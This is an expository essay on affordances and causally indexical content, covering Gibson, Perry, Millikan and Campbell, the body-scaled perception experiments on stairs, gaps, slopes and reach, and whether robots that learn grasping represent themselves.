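# Affordances and causally indexical content in robot learning

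## What is an affordance, and when is a perception about the perceiver?

An affordance is a possibility for action that an object or surface offers to a particular agent. A mug is graspable for someone who can pick it up, a shelf is reachable for someone who can touch it without a stool, and a gap is passable for someone who can walk through it. The American psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the noun in 1966 and gave it its best-known treatment in 1979. The term has since spread from the psychology of perception to design, philosophy and robotics. Roboticists have a practical interest in affordances because a robot that is supposed to pick up mugs has to determine which ones it can pick up with its gripper.

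Affordances interest philosophers because they always involve both an object and an agent. "Graspable" means graspable by someone, so a person who sees a mug as graspable seems to see something about herself as well as the mug. Some philosophers hold that such a perception refers to the perceiver, at least implicitly. Others hold that it uses facts about her hand but is only about the mug. Part of their dispute concerns causally indexical content, meaning content whose significance lies in its direct implications for the subject's own action.

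### Gibson's notion

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, Gibson defined the affordances of the environment as what it offers the animal, for good or ill. His first worked example is the ground, a surface that affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for the animal's weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but those measurements alone wouldn't settle whether the surface affords support, because "large enough" and "rigid enough" depend on the animal. The surface of a pond, for example, supports a water bug but not a person.

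Gibson wrote that an object is graspable only if it has opposite surfaces separated by less than the span of the hand. If *w* is the distance between the surfaces and *s* is the span, the condition is *w* < *s*. In his example, a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

Now take a wide mug without a handle, nine centimetres across. An adult's hand goes round it. A toddler's doesn't, and neither does a robot gripper whose jaws open to eight centimetres. Nothing about the mug differs between the three cases; *w* is the same throughout and only *s* has changed. Put a handle on the mug and it may become graspable for all three, since the surfaces that matter are now those of the handle. (Width isn't the whole story, of course. Fill the mug and it may be too heavy for the toddler to lift, however good her grip.)

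Gibson observed that a surface has to be about knee-high to serve as a seat, and that knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult. Likewise, a tall person can reach a shelf that a short person can't, and a pedestrian can walk through a gap between parked cars that is too narrow for someone pushing a double pram.

Gibson denied that affordances are subjective, arguing partly against the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka. Koffka had held that a postbox has a "demand character", a felt invitation to post letters, only while the observer has a letter to post. For Gibson, the postbox affords letter-mailing the whole time. Needs affect whether someone notices an affordance, but they don't create it. So the mug is still graspable for a person who doesn't want coffee, or who has her back to it. Whether she can grasp it depends on whether it fits her hand, which is as much a fact as the mug's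 width.

If affordances exist whether or not anyone perceives them, people can misperceive them. An adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway perceives an affordance that isn't there and walks into the door. Gibson also discussed the "visual cliff", in which experimenters extend a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but still would not move onto it, missing the support it afforded.

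### Content and correctness

The man who walks into the glass door has made a mistake, and philosophers use the notion of content to describe what kind. The content of a perception, belief or other internal state is how it represents the world as being, which determines what would make it correct or mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares perceptual content to the contents of a newspaper, which are the information in its stories, rather than the contents of a bucket, which are whatever is inside it. Suppose you see a red fish in a mirror without realising that it is a mirror. The fish looks as if it is in front of you, but it is behind you. Your experience has a correctness condition, that there be a red fish in front of you, and the world doesn't meet it.

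The fact that an experience can mislead us does not establish that it has content, though. A car in the driveway may mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, yet the car itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Content requires that experiences themselves can be correct or incorrect, which some philosophers deny. Charles Travis, for instance, holds that perception simply presents us with our surroundings, and that we make mistakes only in what we take those surroundings to be. Most recent work on perception, however, assumes that experiences have correctness conditions, and without that assumption it is hard even to state the question of whether a perception refers to the perceiver.

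Seeing a mug as graspable is correct only if the mug has opposite surfaces that are closer together than *s*, the span of the perceiver's hand. It seems impossible to leave the perceiver out of this correctness condition, because without her *s* has no value. It doesn't follow that her perception is about her, because a theorist writes the condition and can mention things in it that nothing in the perception itself stands for. The main dispute is whether the perceiver is one of those things.

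The distinction between conceptual and nonconceptual content also matters for infants, animals and machines. When we report what someone believes, we normally use only concepts that she has. Her belief that the car is in the driveway is not a belief about an arrangement of particles, even if a physicist could describe the same state of affairs that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) calls this restriction the conceptual constraint, and content that obeys it is conceptual. Nonconceptual content is content that a subject can have without possessing the concepts needed to state it. Gareth Evans introduced the notion into analytic philosophy in 1982. Its defenders have claimed to find such content in ordinary perception, in early stages of visual processing that the person cannot access, and in creatures that seem to have no concepts at all.

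On this view, a one-year-old may see a mug as graspable without having a concept of a mug, of grasping, or of herself. Philosophers have disagreed about whether a creature with no concepts at all can have such nonconceptual content. Christopher Peacocke at first argued that it cannot, José Luis Bermúdez argued that it can, and Peacocke later agreed with him. The answer matters because if representing oneself required the concept that adults express with "I", we could rule out self-representation in infants and robots without studying them. If nonconceptual content can exist without concepts, we have to study them to find out whether they represent themselves.

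### Perry's bear

The standard example of a mental state that is about oneself in the way that matters for action comes from Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977). In it, two people believe that a bear is about to attack Perry. One of them, Perry himself, rolls up in a ball and tries to keep still, while the other runs for help. They act differently although they agree about who is in danger and from what.

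Perry then varied the case so that each of the two thinks "A bear is about to attack me." Their beliefs now concern different people, yet both roll up. What a person does therefore seems to depend on *how* he thinks of the victim, and knowing who the victim is under some other description isn't enough. In the same paper, Perry described an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he learns, he doesn't know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "This place is aisle five."

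Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry argued that some of them are essential to explaining what people do. In his example, he follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that customer. "I came to believe that I am making a mess" explains why he stopped and looked in his own cart, but "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if we add that he believed "I am John Perry", which again contains an indexical.

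In a variation that is perhaps the most useful part of the paper for understanding perception, Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle. The shopper sees his own reflection, takes it for somebody else, and thinks "*He* is making a mess." This belief is about himself, since he is the man he sees, but it makes him push the cart faster. So a person can perceive himself, and have true beliefs about the person he perceives, without any first-person content, meaning content about himself *as* himself, which he would express with "I" or "my".

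The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) presents the bear case as an argument that the two hikers differ in belief in a way that no list of the ordinary facts each accepts will capture. Perry's solution was to distinguish the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. Two people who think "A bear is about to attack me" are in the same state but believe different things. We need to know their state to predict what they'll do.

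It is less clear how much of this carries over from belief to perception. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revised version of a 1990 paper, Millikan granted that an agent who thinks of herself needs a special way of doing so, one connected directly to her abilities to act, but denied that this makes the thought indexical. She argued that listeners have to work out who is speaking because the word "I" changes its reference from speaker to speaker, whereas a person's inner term for herself would always refer to her, so she would have nothing to work out. The term is special because of its role in producing action. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) replied that he had never meant to posit an inner "I". In his example, he is sitting in a bar and sees the waiter put down a full mug of beer. He learns something about the waiter and the mug, and also something about himself,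 that he has a full mug of beer in front of him. Then he reaches out and drinks. He doesn't need anything like an inner word for himself to do this.

The two agree on that much, so we should be careful about concluding that a perception contains something that stands for the perceiver just because it gives her information about herself.

### Three claims about a graspable mug

People who write about affordances often say that perceiving them involves the self. That can mean at least three things.

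1. **Dependence.** Whether the mug is graspable depends on the agent's body.
2. **Sensitivity.** The agent's perception of the mug as graspable takes that dependence into account, so that a relevant difference in her body would make a difference to what she perceives.
3. **Representation.** The agent's perception represents the agent.

Dependence is a claim about mugs and hands, and it would be true even if nobody ever looked at a mug. The comparison of five-inch and ten-inch cubes is enough to make it plausible.

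An affordance can depend on a perceiver's body without her perception being sensitive to that body. Suppose a hiker puts on a bulky rucksack and no longer fits through a narrow gap between two rocks. If the gap looks as passable as before, her perception hasn't adjusted to her new width, and she gets stuck. If the gap now looks too tight, her perception is sensitive to the change. A tape measure gives the same reading for the gap whoever holds it, so the reading can be accurate without being sensitive to anyone's body.

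Millikan gives some reason to doubt that being sensitive to something guarantees representing it. She pointed out that to act at all, an agent has to take account of the size and weight of things relative to its own size and strength, and of distances relative to how far it can reach, climb or jump. But it can take account of something without any part of its perception standing for it. She compared this to the honey bee's dance, which shows other bees the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, although no element of the dance stands for either. Nothing in the dance could be altered to give the direction relative to the moon instead. She argued that vision shows where things are relative to the viewer in much the same way. The matter remains open, because Millikan also held that perception represents the viewer's spatial relations to things, and one may wonder how it can do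 so without representing the viewer.

Gibson moved quickly between the three claims. He held that light carries information specifying what the environment is useful for, together with information specifying the observer's own body, legs, hands and mouth, and he concluded that "to perceive the world is to co-perceive oneself." The premise, if true, explains how sensitivity is possible, because a perceiver who has both kinds of information at once can fit her perception to her body. The conclusion is much stronger, since someone could accept everything Gibson wrote about this information and still hold that what she perceives is just a mug of a size she can handle.

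A robot that films its own arm represents part of itself in some sense, as does the shopper in Perry's mirror example who glares at his reflection, but neither representation need have first-person content. When philosophers argue that affordance perception refers to the perceiver, they mean something closer to "within *my* grasp" than to "within the grasp of that person there". A picture of one's own hand would therefore not by itself settle whether a perception refers to the perceiver in this sense.

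### What a learned robot system is

The relevant robots learn from examples what they can do. Their sensor input consists of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image or the angle of each joint in the arm. These numbers go into a network, a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, compares each output with a recorded answer, called the training label, and adjusts the settings to bring the output closer to that answer. For grasping, the label can be as simple as 1 if the gripper came up holding the mug and 0 if it came up empty. After training, the network takes an image of a new mug and outputs, for instance, an estimate of the chance that a grasp at a certain spot will succeed. Other software uses such estimates to choose an action, and the motors carry it out.

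Dependence holds for a machine like this, because what it can do depends on its body. A gripper that opens to eight centimetres cannot close round a nine-centimetre mug, and a label of 1 or 0 records whether a particular gripper succeeded with a particular mug. It is harder to judge whether what the machine learns is also sensitive to this dependence, or even represents the machine itself. The gripper affected every label and so helped to shape the network, but the network may never have received any number that describes the gripper. If someone fitted a wider one, the network's estimates might stay exactly the same. Which of these three claims, then, hold of robots that learn affordances?

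## How does the body set what people see as reachable or passable?

For forty years, psychologists have tested whether people's judgements of what they can climb or pass through depend on their own bodies. In some experiments they compare people of different sizes. In others they change one person's body, with blocks under the feet or weights round the ankles, and check whether her judgements change too.

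### Stairs and leg length

The best known of these experiments is William Warren's 1984 study of stairs, which *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* treats as the field's standard reference. Warren showed steps of different heights to groups of short and tall people and asked them which they could climb. As *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* explains, he defined a person's critical step as the one they judged climbable half of the times they saw it. The tall group's critical steps were higher, but in both groups the critical step's height was about 0.88 of leg length.

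Two people whose legs are 75 and 90 centimetres long should have climbing limits of 0.88 × 75 = 66 centimetres and 0.88 × 90 = 79 centimetres. A 70-centimetre step is 0.93 of the first person's leg length and 0.78 of the second's, so the first should judge it too high and the second should judge it climbable. A ratio like this is body-scaled, meaning that it gives the step's height in units of the climber's own body.

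Warren's short and tall participants also preferred the same step height relative to their leg length. *A Systematic Review on Perceptual-Motor Calibration to Changes in Action Capabilities*, by Van Andel, Cole and Pepping, gives this height as 0.26 of leg length, which is about 20 centimetres for the first of our two climbers and 23 for the second. Warren could predict the preference from measurements of how much energy people spend on stairs of different heights, because the steps that looked most comfortable were roughly the ones that took the least energy to climb.

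Warren's model explains the figure of 0.88 mechanically. The highest climbable step is *R* = *L* + *U* − *K*, where *L* is the length of the whole leg, *U* of the upper leg and *K* of the lower leg. An idealised climber stands on one straight leg, with the hip at height *L*, and lifts the other thigh until it points straight up, which few people can do. The raised knee is then *U* above the hip and the lower leg hangs down from it, so the foot is at height *L* + *U* − *K*. If the upper leg makes up 44 per cent of the leg and the lower leg 56 per cent, *R* is 0.88*L*. People differ much less in these proportions than in height, which is why one ratio can fit both groups.

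So people can judge by eye roughly the highest step that the geometry of their legs allows. They may not use leg length to do so, though. Tall people also have longer arms and higher eyes, and comparing two groups doesn't show whether leg length, arm length or eye height matters to vision.

### Gaps, shoulders and eye height

In 1987, Warren and Suzanne Whang studied the same problem with gaps instead of stairs. Participants judged whether they could walk through an opening without turning their shoulders. According to *Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances*, they judged an opening passable if it was at least 1.16 times as wide as their shoulders. By this ratio, someone with 40-centimetre shoulders would need an opening about 46 centimetres wide, and someone with 50-centimetre shoulders would need 58 centimetres.

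Broad and narrow adults both start to turn their shoulders when they walk through openings 1.2 to 1.3 times their shoulder width, which leaves them more room than they say they need. The width at which people turn and the width they say they need are both limits of passability in some sense. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define such critical points very differently, some as the smallest doorway a person can get through and others as the highest barrier that makes a person duck, which makes studies hard to compare. The ratios are more useful for comparing different bodies in the same task than for comparing tasks.

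How could anyone see a gap in units of her own shoulders? Warren and Whang's answer relied on eye height. If the ground is level, the horizon is at the height of the observer's eyes, whatever that height is. Call it *E*. If the base of the gap appears at an angle γ below the horizon, its distance is *E* / tan γ. If the gap spans a visual angle α, its width *G* is twice that distance times tan(α/2). Dividing by *E* gives

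*G* / *E* = 2 tan(α/2) / tan γ.

Both angles are available in the light that reaches the eye, so the observer can see how wide the gap is *in eye heights* without knowing her eye height, the distance or the width in centimetres.

She also needs the ratio of her shoulder width to her eye height. Suppose her eyes are 160 centimetres above the ground and her shoulders are 45 centimetres wide. The narrowest gap she'd accept is 1.16 × 45 = 52 centimetres, or 0.33 of her eye height. A 50-centimetre gap is only 0.31 of her eye height, so it should look too narrow. If the floor around the gap is raised without her noticing, so that her eyes seem to be only 140 centimetres above the ground, the same gap becomes 0.36 of her apparent eye height and should look passable, although neither the gap nor her body has changed. When Warren and Whang manipulated apparent eye height, judgements of passability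 shifted in the direction this account predicts.

That result is strong evidence that eye height contributes to the judgement. It also means that a person's judgements can depend on her body and still be wrong about it, since misleading her about her eye height can mislead her about which gaps her shoulders will fit through.

### Blocks under the feet

In his 1987 experiments, Leonard Mark had standing participants judge the highest seat they could sit on, in one condition with ten-centimetre blocks on their feet. According to Walter, Peterson and colleagues (2019) in *Sensitivity to changes in dynamic affordances for walking*, the blocks raised the highest seat participants could manage, but their first judgements were too low and still fitted their ability without blocks. The judgements improved over a series of trials, although participants could not practise sitting in the blocks and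 received no feedback.

Eye height alone would not have corrected the error. Suppose a woman's eyes are at 160 centimetres and the highest seat she can manage is 80 centimetres, half her eye height. The blocks raise both figures by ten, to 170 and 90, so the right proportion is now about 0.53. If she keeps using one half, she'll put the limit at 85 centimetres, which is too low. She has to learn a new proportion, an adjustment psychologists call recalibration.

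In follow-up work, Mark and his colleagues found that movements such as postural sway, the slight rocking of anyone who stands upright, were both necessary and sufficient for the improvement. This is surprising because swaying is nothing like sitting down. Presumably, how the view shifts during sway depends on how high the eyes are and how the body is now balanced. In a later experiment with blocks of the same height, however, many participants improved even when they stood normally, so some of what looks like recalibration to the blocks may be people getting better at an unfamiliar judgement.

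Van Andel and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in which researchers altered what people could do. They concluded that recalibration is fast when the available exploration matches the task. Drivers in a simulator, for example, learn how hard a car can brake by braking. In one study, professional baseball players adjusted to a weighted bat in about three swings. In another, they needed five swings for a bat lighter than usual and ten for a heavier one. People who walked through doorways with an artificially enlarged belly became more accurate at judging which doorways they could pass. The participants were mostly young, with reported mean ages between 18 and 33 apart from one group of infants, and many were students. We know much less about whether older people recalibrate as they lose strength, and some researchers suspect that failing to do so contributes to falls.

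### Strength, balance and skill

Leg length limits which steps a person can climb, but two people with equally long legs may differ greatly in strength. Scaling by size uses dimensions such as leg length or shoulder width, while scaling by ability uses what the person can do with their body. If perception were scaled only by size, a staircase would look the same to someone after they sprained an ankle, and they would have to remember not to attempt it.

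Walter and colleagues tested how sensitive people are to changes in their own ability by adding weight to their bodies. They taped out a path 8.9 metres long and 30 centimetres wide on a basketball court, and asked 14 adults how far they could walk along it without stepping on the lines. The participants judged this without weights, in a 9.1-kilogram vest, and with 4.55 kilograms on each ankle. Before judging, they stepped in place blindfolded, so that they could feel the weights but not try them out on the path. They made eight judgements in each condition, all before walking the path.

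The participants gave shorter distances with the weights than without, and the weights affected how far they could then walk. Their judgements in both weighted conditions also rose over the eight trials, by about 15 centimetres a trial with the vest and 12 with the ankle weights, which brought them closer to actual performance. The judgements without weights did not change reliably, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to growing familiarity with the task, as one might with Mark's blocks. Fourteen people is a small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern among crew members on a ship at sea, where the deck was moving as well. A rule that used only leg length would have missed the effect of the ankle weights, because they don't change leg length.

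Infants on slopes are an even clearer case, because learning to walk changes what they can do far faster than growth changes their size. In a study published in 1997, the developmental psychologist Karen Adolph followed infants from crawling to walking. Inexperienced crawlers tried to go down slopes much too steep for them, and an experimenter had to catch them. After some weeks of crawling, they had become good at telling which slopes were safe, and they avoided the risky ones or found another way down. When they started to walk, they again headed straight over the edge of impossibly steep slopes, and had to learn a second time which slopes they could manage.

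A baby's judgements of slopes don't carry over from crawling to her first week of walking, even though she is barely bigger than she was the week before, which suggests that body size isn't all that matters. She seems to have learned which slopes she could manage by crawling, and this didn't help her balance upright. By 14 months, some experienced walkers can adjust quickly to a further change. In an experiment by Adolph and Avolio (2000), which van Andel and colleagues include in their review, infants of that age adapted their descents to the extra load of a weighted vest. They appeared to use exploratory movements to find out how risky a slope was.

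### Reaching with a stick

A tool changes what a person can do without changing her body, so the limits that matter are those of the person together with her equipment. If her arm reaches 70 centimetres and a stick usefully adds 40, a cup 90 centimetres away is out of reach of her hand but within reach of the stick. To judge reach well, she has to take account of what she is holding, and people do this for other actions too. Adults in wheelchairs take the chair's width into account when they try to get through openings, and people on crutches can judge how wide an expanse they could step over. In the crutches experiment, judgements still scaled with leg length, but they also reflected how well each person could do the task with crutches.

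Jessica Witt, Dennis Proffitt and William Epstein made the bolder claim in 2005 that using a tool to reach a target makes it look nearer, as well as bringing it within reach. People in their study estimated the distance to targets just beyond arm's length, and gave shorter estimates when they reached with a baton than when they reached without one. Holding the baton shortened the estimates only if people intended to use it.

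### Do hills look steeper to tired people?

That interpretation belongs to the theory of action-specific perception, which Proffitt did much to develop. According to the theory, a person's ability to act changes how large, far or steep things look to her. Researchers have reported that hills look steeper to people who are tired, carrying a heavy pack or low on blood sugar. Proffitt argued in 2006 that this is useful because seeing a climb as steep leads people to plan for it according to the energy they have. *Does perceived steepness deter stair climbing*, a study of pedestrians who could choose between stairs and an escalator, objected that no behavioural evidence supported this part of his account.

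Other critics doubt that a heavy pack makes hills look any different. Experimenters record only participants' answers, such as a number of degrees, and the pack might affect those answers without changing how the hill looks. In 2009, Frank Durgin and colleagues gave some participants a cover story that the pack contained equipment for recording their muscle activity. These participants did not rate the slope as steeper than people without a pack did. The earlier effect may therefore have come from participants who guessed what the pack was for and gave the answers they thought were expected.

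Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2014) tested a similar claim about gaps. Earlier researchers had reported that people who hold a wide rod across their bodies estimate openings to be narrower. Firestone and Scholl had participants give their estimates by adjusting a second opening to match the first. If the rod made openings look narrower, it should have affected both openings equally, and the two distortions should have cancelled out. Participants holding the rod still gave narrower estimates, so the rod can't simply have made openings look narrower.

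Neither experiment rules out every effect of ability on appearance, and a cover story that removes an effect in one setting may not remove it in another. Still, given these results, a higher estimate of a hill's steepness is not by itself evidence that the hill looks steeper. Independent evidence also shows that different measures of perception can give different results. When researchers made people taller with shoes or a helmet, the participants left a larger safety margin as they walked under barriers, but their judgements about whether they could get under did not change.

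The findings about stairs and gaps hold despite this criticism, because they don't depend on a step looking higher to a short person. Our two climbers might both see the 70-centimetre step as the same height, while only one sees it as climbable.

### A represented body or a unit of measurement?

These experiments are good evidence that affordance perception is sensitive to the perceiver's body. It is harder to test whether it also represents her body, because two different mechanisms would produce the same ratios. The visual system of the woman with 45-centimetre shoulders might hold an estimate of her shoulder width, work out the width of the gap, and compare the two. In that case, something in her represents her shoulders. Or it might simply treat a gap as passable whenever *G* / *E* is above 0.33, a threshold adjusted by years of squeezing and bumping. Her shoulders would then have helped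 to set the threshold, but nothing in her would need to represent them.

We measure things in units of the body without constantly measuring the body. Someone who finds that a table is six hand spans wide and a doorway is five can conclude that the table won't fit through, even if she doesn't know how big her hand is.

One way to separate the two mechanisms is to test whether practice with one action improves judgements about others. It should if people rely on a single estimate of their body, whereas separate thresholds would each need their own practice. Adolph's infants seem to support separate thresholds, because what they knew about slopes as crawlers did not help them as walkers. Mark's and Walter's results suggest a single estimate, since Mark's participants judged sitting better after swaying, and Walter's judged a path better after just stepping on the spot. However, an infant learning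 an entirely new way to move may not be a good model for an adult with blocks on her feet, and none of these experiments was designed to measure how widely practice improves judgements.

Some researchers who study body image use passability judgements to find out how large people think their bodies are. *Owning an Overweight or Underweight Body*, which distinguishes the physical body from the experienced and virtual ones, describes affordances as a link between a person's perceived body and the limits her surroundings impose. If a woman who feels wider than she is asks for a wider gap, an estimate of her width probably influences her judgement. But that estimate might be used before she sees the gap as passable or too narrow, and contribute nothing to what her perception is about, just as a customer's chest measurement determines how a tailor cuts a jacket without making the jacket about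 the chest.

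## What is causally indexical content?

Two people can give different answers about whether the same gap is passable, and both be right. The content of such judgements has direct implications for the subject's own action, and the philosopher John Campbell called it causally indexical in *Past, Space, and Self* (1994).

Seuchter (2020), in *Action-Related Representations*, lists several of Campbell's examples of causally indexical content: a weight I can easily lift, something too hot for me to handle, a gap I can jump over, and something within reach. Most of these phrases contain "I" or "me", but Campbell wrote that a creature could represent things as within or out of reach "without having the ability to think using the first person". Seuchter therefore applies the notion to squirrels, cats, chimpanzees and human infants as well as to adults. He doesn't extend it to everything a person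 can do with an object. Seeing needles as good for knitting a scarf, for example, requires a network of concepts and skills, whereas infants learn to reach very early.

### Why "causal" and why "indexical"

"Too heavy to lift" is causal because it concerns what will happen if the subject acts on the thing: she'll pull and the suitcase will stay where it is. Suppose that she reads on the airport scales that the suitcase weighs 23 kilograms. This tells her whether to try lifting it only if she also knows roughly how much she can lift. If she sees it as too heavy to lift, she needs no further premise before she goes to find a trolley. In Seuchter's example, a cat that represents a gap as too far to jump over will normally not jump. (Normally, because a cat with a dog behind it may try anyway.)

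To illustrate the view of indexical thought that she went on to criticise, Millikan described a traveller who knows that the 8:25 train goes to Boston but can't use this knowledge until he recognises that the train over there is the 8:25. Campbell's examples show that, to act, people also need to know what they can do. The woman at the airport may recognise the suitcase as hers and still not know whether she can lift it.

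The content is indexical because what it applies to varies with the user, as it does with "here". If someone in Leeds says "It's raining here" and someone in York says "It isn't raining here", they aren't contradicting each other, because they are in different places. Similarly, a child who finds a suitcase too heavy to lift isn't contradicting her father, who doesn't, because they differ in what they can do.

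Seuchter says that causal indexicals refer to the causal powers, meaning the abilities and skills, of whoever uses them. "Refer" may be too strong. Someone in Leeds who says "here" is referring to Leeds, but a child who judges a suitcase too heavy to lift may be thinking only about the suitcase, even though her strength determines whether she is right.

Causal indexicals also differ from words such as "left" and "down", which are closely connected with action too. Gareth Evans held that such words get their meaning from the subject's possible behaviour. "Down" can't mean "where my feet are", for instance, because the feet of someone hanging upside down are above them. But two people who stand on the same spot in turn, facing the same way, will agree about what is on the left, even if their arms differ in length and they disagree about what is within reach.

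Some philosophers doubt that indexicality has much to do with action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, Cappelen and Dever (2013) mainly attacked the claim that explaining an action always requires an indexical thought. This criticism, even if correct, doesn't damage Campbell's notion, which requires only that some representations bear directly on action and that what they apply to depends on the user's abilities.

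### When is "within reach" correct?

Let *d*(*s*, *x*) be the distance from a subject *s* to an object *x*, and let *r*(*s*) be how far *s* can reach. Then

"*x* is within reach", as used by *s*, is correct only if *d*(*s*, *x*) ≤ *r*(*s*).

Suppose a girl and her mother sit on opposite sides of a table, each 70 centimetres from a cup between them. The girl's arm is 60 centimetres long and her mother's is 75, and neither leans forward, so we can treat arm length as reach. If each takes the cup to be within reach, the girl is mistaken, because 70 is more than 60, but her mother may well be right, because 70 is less than 75. We applied the same rule to both and changed only the subject.

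The thought "the cup is within reach" is correct for one of the two, the girl or her mother, and mistaken for the other, because the rule for when it is correct depends on the thinker's own reach and doesn't name either of them. "The cup is within the mother's reach" is correct whether the girl or her mother thinks it, since both thoughts concern the mother's arm. "The cup is 70 centimetres away" is also correct for both of them, since it doesn't concern anyone's arm.

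If the girl and her mother both take the cup to be within reach, they are in the same state of mind, like Perry's two hikers, and both may stretch out a hand. The mother picks up the cup, but the girl can't reach it.

The condition uses "only if" because other things besides distance matter. A cup 50 centimetres away behind a window is out of reach for both of them. The same subject's reach can also change. When the girl's arm has grown to 75 centimetres, she'll be right to judge that a cup 70 centimetres away is within reach, as she would be today with a long enough stick. We can write similar conditions for Campbell's other examples. For instance, "*x* is too heavy to lift", as used by *s*, is correct only if the weight of *x* exceeds the most that *s* can lift.

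Each case depends on what the subject can actually do, even if her brain is using outdated information. In an experiment that Seuchter describes, Cardinali and colleagues (2009) had people pick up an object with a 40-centimetre grabber for 15 minutes. When the participants used their bare hands again, the timing of their reaching movements had changed and their arms' peak acceleration was lower. The researchers concluded that the participants' brains now represented the arm as longer. The experiment measured movements, not judgements of reach, so we don't know whether anyone would have misjudged how far away a cup could be and still be reachable. But if someone did take a cup to be within reach because her brain overestimated the length of her arm, she would be wrong, since her reach returned to normal when she put down the grabber.

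### Distance in steps

Campbell's account leaves fairly open how an animal without concepts could have such content. Seuchter, who finds the notion sketchy, suggests that the animal represents features of its surroundings in terms of movements it could make. He compares this to typing a PIN at a cash machine. After enough practice, people rely on their finger movements, and they hesitate at a Japanese machine with the digits in a single row. He concedes there is no direct evidence that people store a PIN as a pattern of movement.

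His better example is the desert ant. It wanders until it finds food and then walks straight back to the nest, across ground with hardly any landmarks. It gets its direction from the sun. If an experimenter moves it to another spot on its way home, it continues parallel to its original path. To find out how it measures distance, Wittlinger and colleagues (2006) shortened the legs of some ants and put others on stilts. The ants with shortened legs stopped before the nest, and the ants on stilts walked past it. This suggests that they were counting steps.

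An ant set to take *n* steps of length *l* has the distance *d* to its nest right only if *n* × *l* = *d*. If the nest is 10 metres away and each step is one centimetre long, the ant needs 1,000 steps. If stilts lengthen its step to 1.3 centimetres, the same 1,000 steps take it 13 metres, three metres too far. "A thousand steps away" therefore refers to a different distance for an ant with longer legs, much as "within reach" covers a larger area for a person with longer arms.

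Seuchter concludes that the ant's representation relates implicitly to the ant, since the steps are its own. That seems right if it means only that the ant represents the distance in units of its own stride. The experiment gives no reason to think that anything in the ant represents the length of its legs. The ants on stilts didn't take fewer steps, which they could have done with an accurate estimate of that length.

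### Practical and reflective grasp

In *Objects and Objectivity*, Campbell (1994) argued that an animal that finds its way by keeping track of its own movements "need not be thinking of itself at all". Its ability to track its movements may consist only in updating the direction and distance to its target as it moves.

He was responding to the argument that a creature can't think about places unless it can think about physical objects, because places are too alike to tell apart without them. In his account, physical objects have a causal structure in which their properties work together. A bowl-shaped thing will hold water if it is made of glass but not wire mesh, so its shape affects what it does only in combination with its material. A pool of light on a wall has no such structure. How it looks now depends on the projector, not on anything that happened to the pool of light a minute ago.

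Campbell's main example is a rat in a water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden just under the surface. The rat learns to swim to the platform from anywhere in the pool, using landmarks around the edge. According to a simple model by Wilkie and Palfrey (1987), the rat records its distance from each landmark while it is on the platform. Back in the water, it compares these distances with its current ones. It swims towards landmarks that are now too far and away from those that are too close, and its course is the combined result.

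Suppose a lamp was 50 centimetres from the platform and a black square was 120. The rat is now 110 centimetres from the lamp and 80 from the square, so it swims towards the lamp and away from the square. When the distances to all the landmarks match the ones it recorded, it should be on the platform.

The rat doesn't need to determine whether the lamp and the square are physical objects. Pools of light would work just as well if they stayed in place. Its target is different because the rat is going to do something with it. An animal expects food to have some lasting effect on it and expects its young, once fed, to stay fed for a while. But Campbell argued that the animal may still think of the target as having only "a single-track property, such as edibility, relating to its own interaction with it".

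A property like edibility is single-track because it is tied directly to one kind of interaction. A rat that treats something as edible eats it, whereas a thing's being bowl-shaped does not by itself call for any particular action. Edibility also fits the term "causally indexical" well, though Campbell did not use that term in the lecture. Eucalyptus leaves are edible for a koala but not for us, and taking something to be edible has direct implications for what to do with it.

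Campbell held that the rat grasps the causal significance of space in practice. You can't use a platform without getting to it, and the rat shows its grasp of this by swimming there. It can exploit its relation to the platform without having any thought about itself, the platform and the relation between them.

Someone with a reflective grasp can also think about interactions in which she isn't taking part. She might work out that a loose boat will drift into a jetty, even if she is far away and doesn't intend to do anything about it. To do this, she needs to understand how objects affect one another, and her own interactions with the world are just one case of this. Campbell compared the result to a diary, a record of events that someone may keep even if it doesn't help her decide what to do next. He thought that people need this kind of understanding to think of their own lives as having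 a history. Whether simpler self-awareness also needs it is a separate question.

A better map doesn't by itself give an animal a reflective grasp. In a more powerful model by the neuroscientist John O'Keefe, the animal finds the geometric centre of its surroundings and a fixed direction based on how the landmarks are distributed. Neither changes as the animal moves. The animal records where each target lies relative to the centre, so it can compute a direct route to any target from wherever it is. Campbell still counted its grasp as practical, because the map has physical significance for the animal only through its use in getting around.

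### Brewer's objection

Brewer (1994), in *Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times*, the commentary on Campbell's lecture, objected that this contrast may lie in what a subject does with a representation rather than in its content. For example, he could use his representation of Oxford to think about who would arrive first if several people took different routes from St Catherine's College to the Philosophy Centre, or to find his own way home. He saw no reason to suppose that the streets and distances he represented were any different in the two cases.

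Brewer also suggested that some people might be capable of only one of these uses. Patients with unilateral neglect fail to attend to one side of space, usually after brain damage. One of them might reason competently about a map-like representation of his town but get lost in its streets because he ignores every landmark on his left and turns only to the right. Someone else might get around easily but be unable to use the same representation to solve an abstract problem. Brewer didn't describe actual patients who fit these cases exactly, but conceivable cases are enough to show that a difference in use doesn't prove a difference in content. An animal may use its representations only to get around because of its limited intelligence or its needs.

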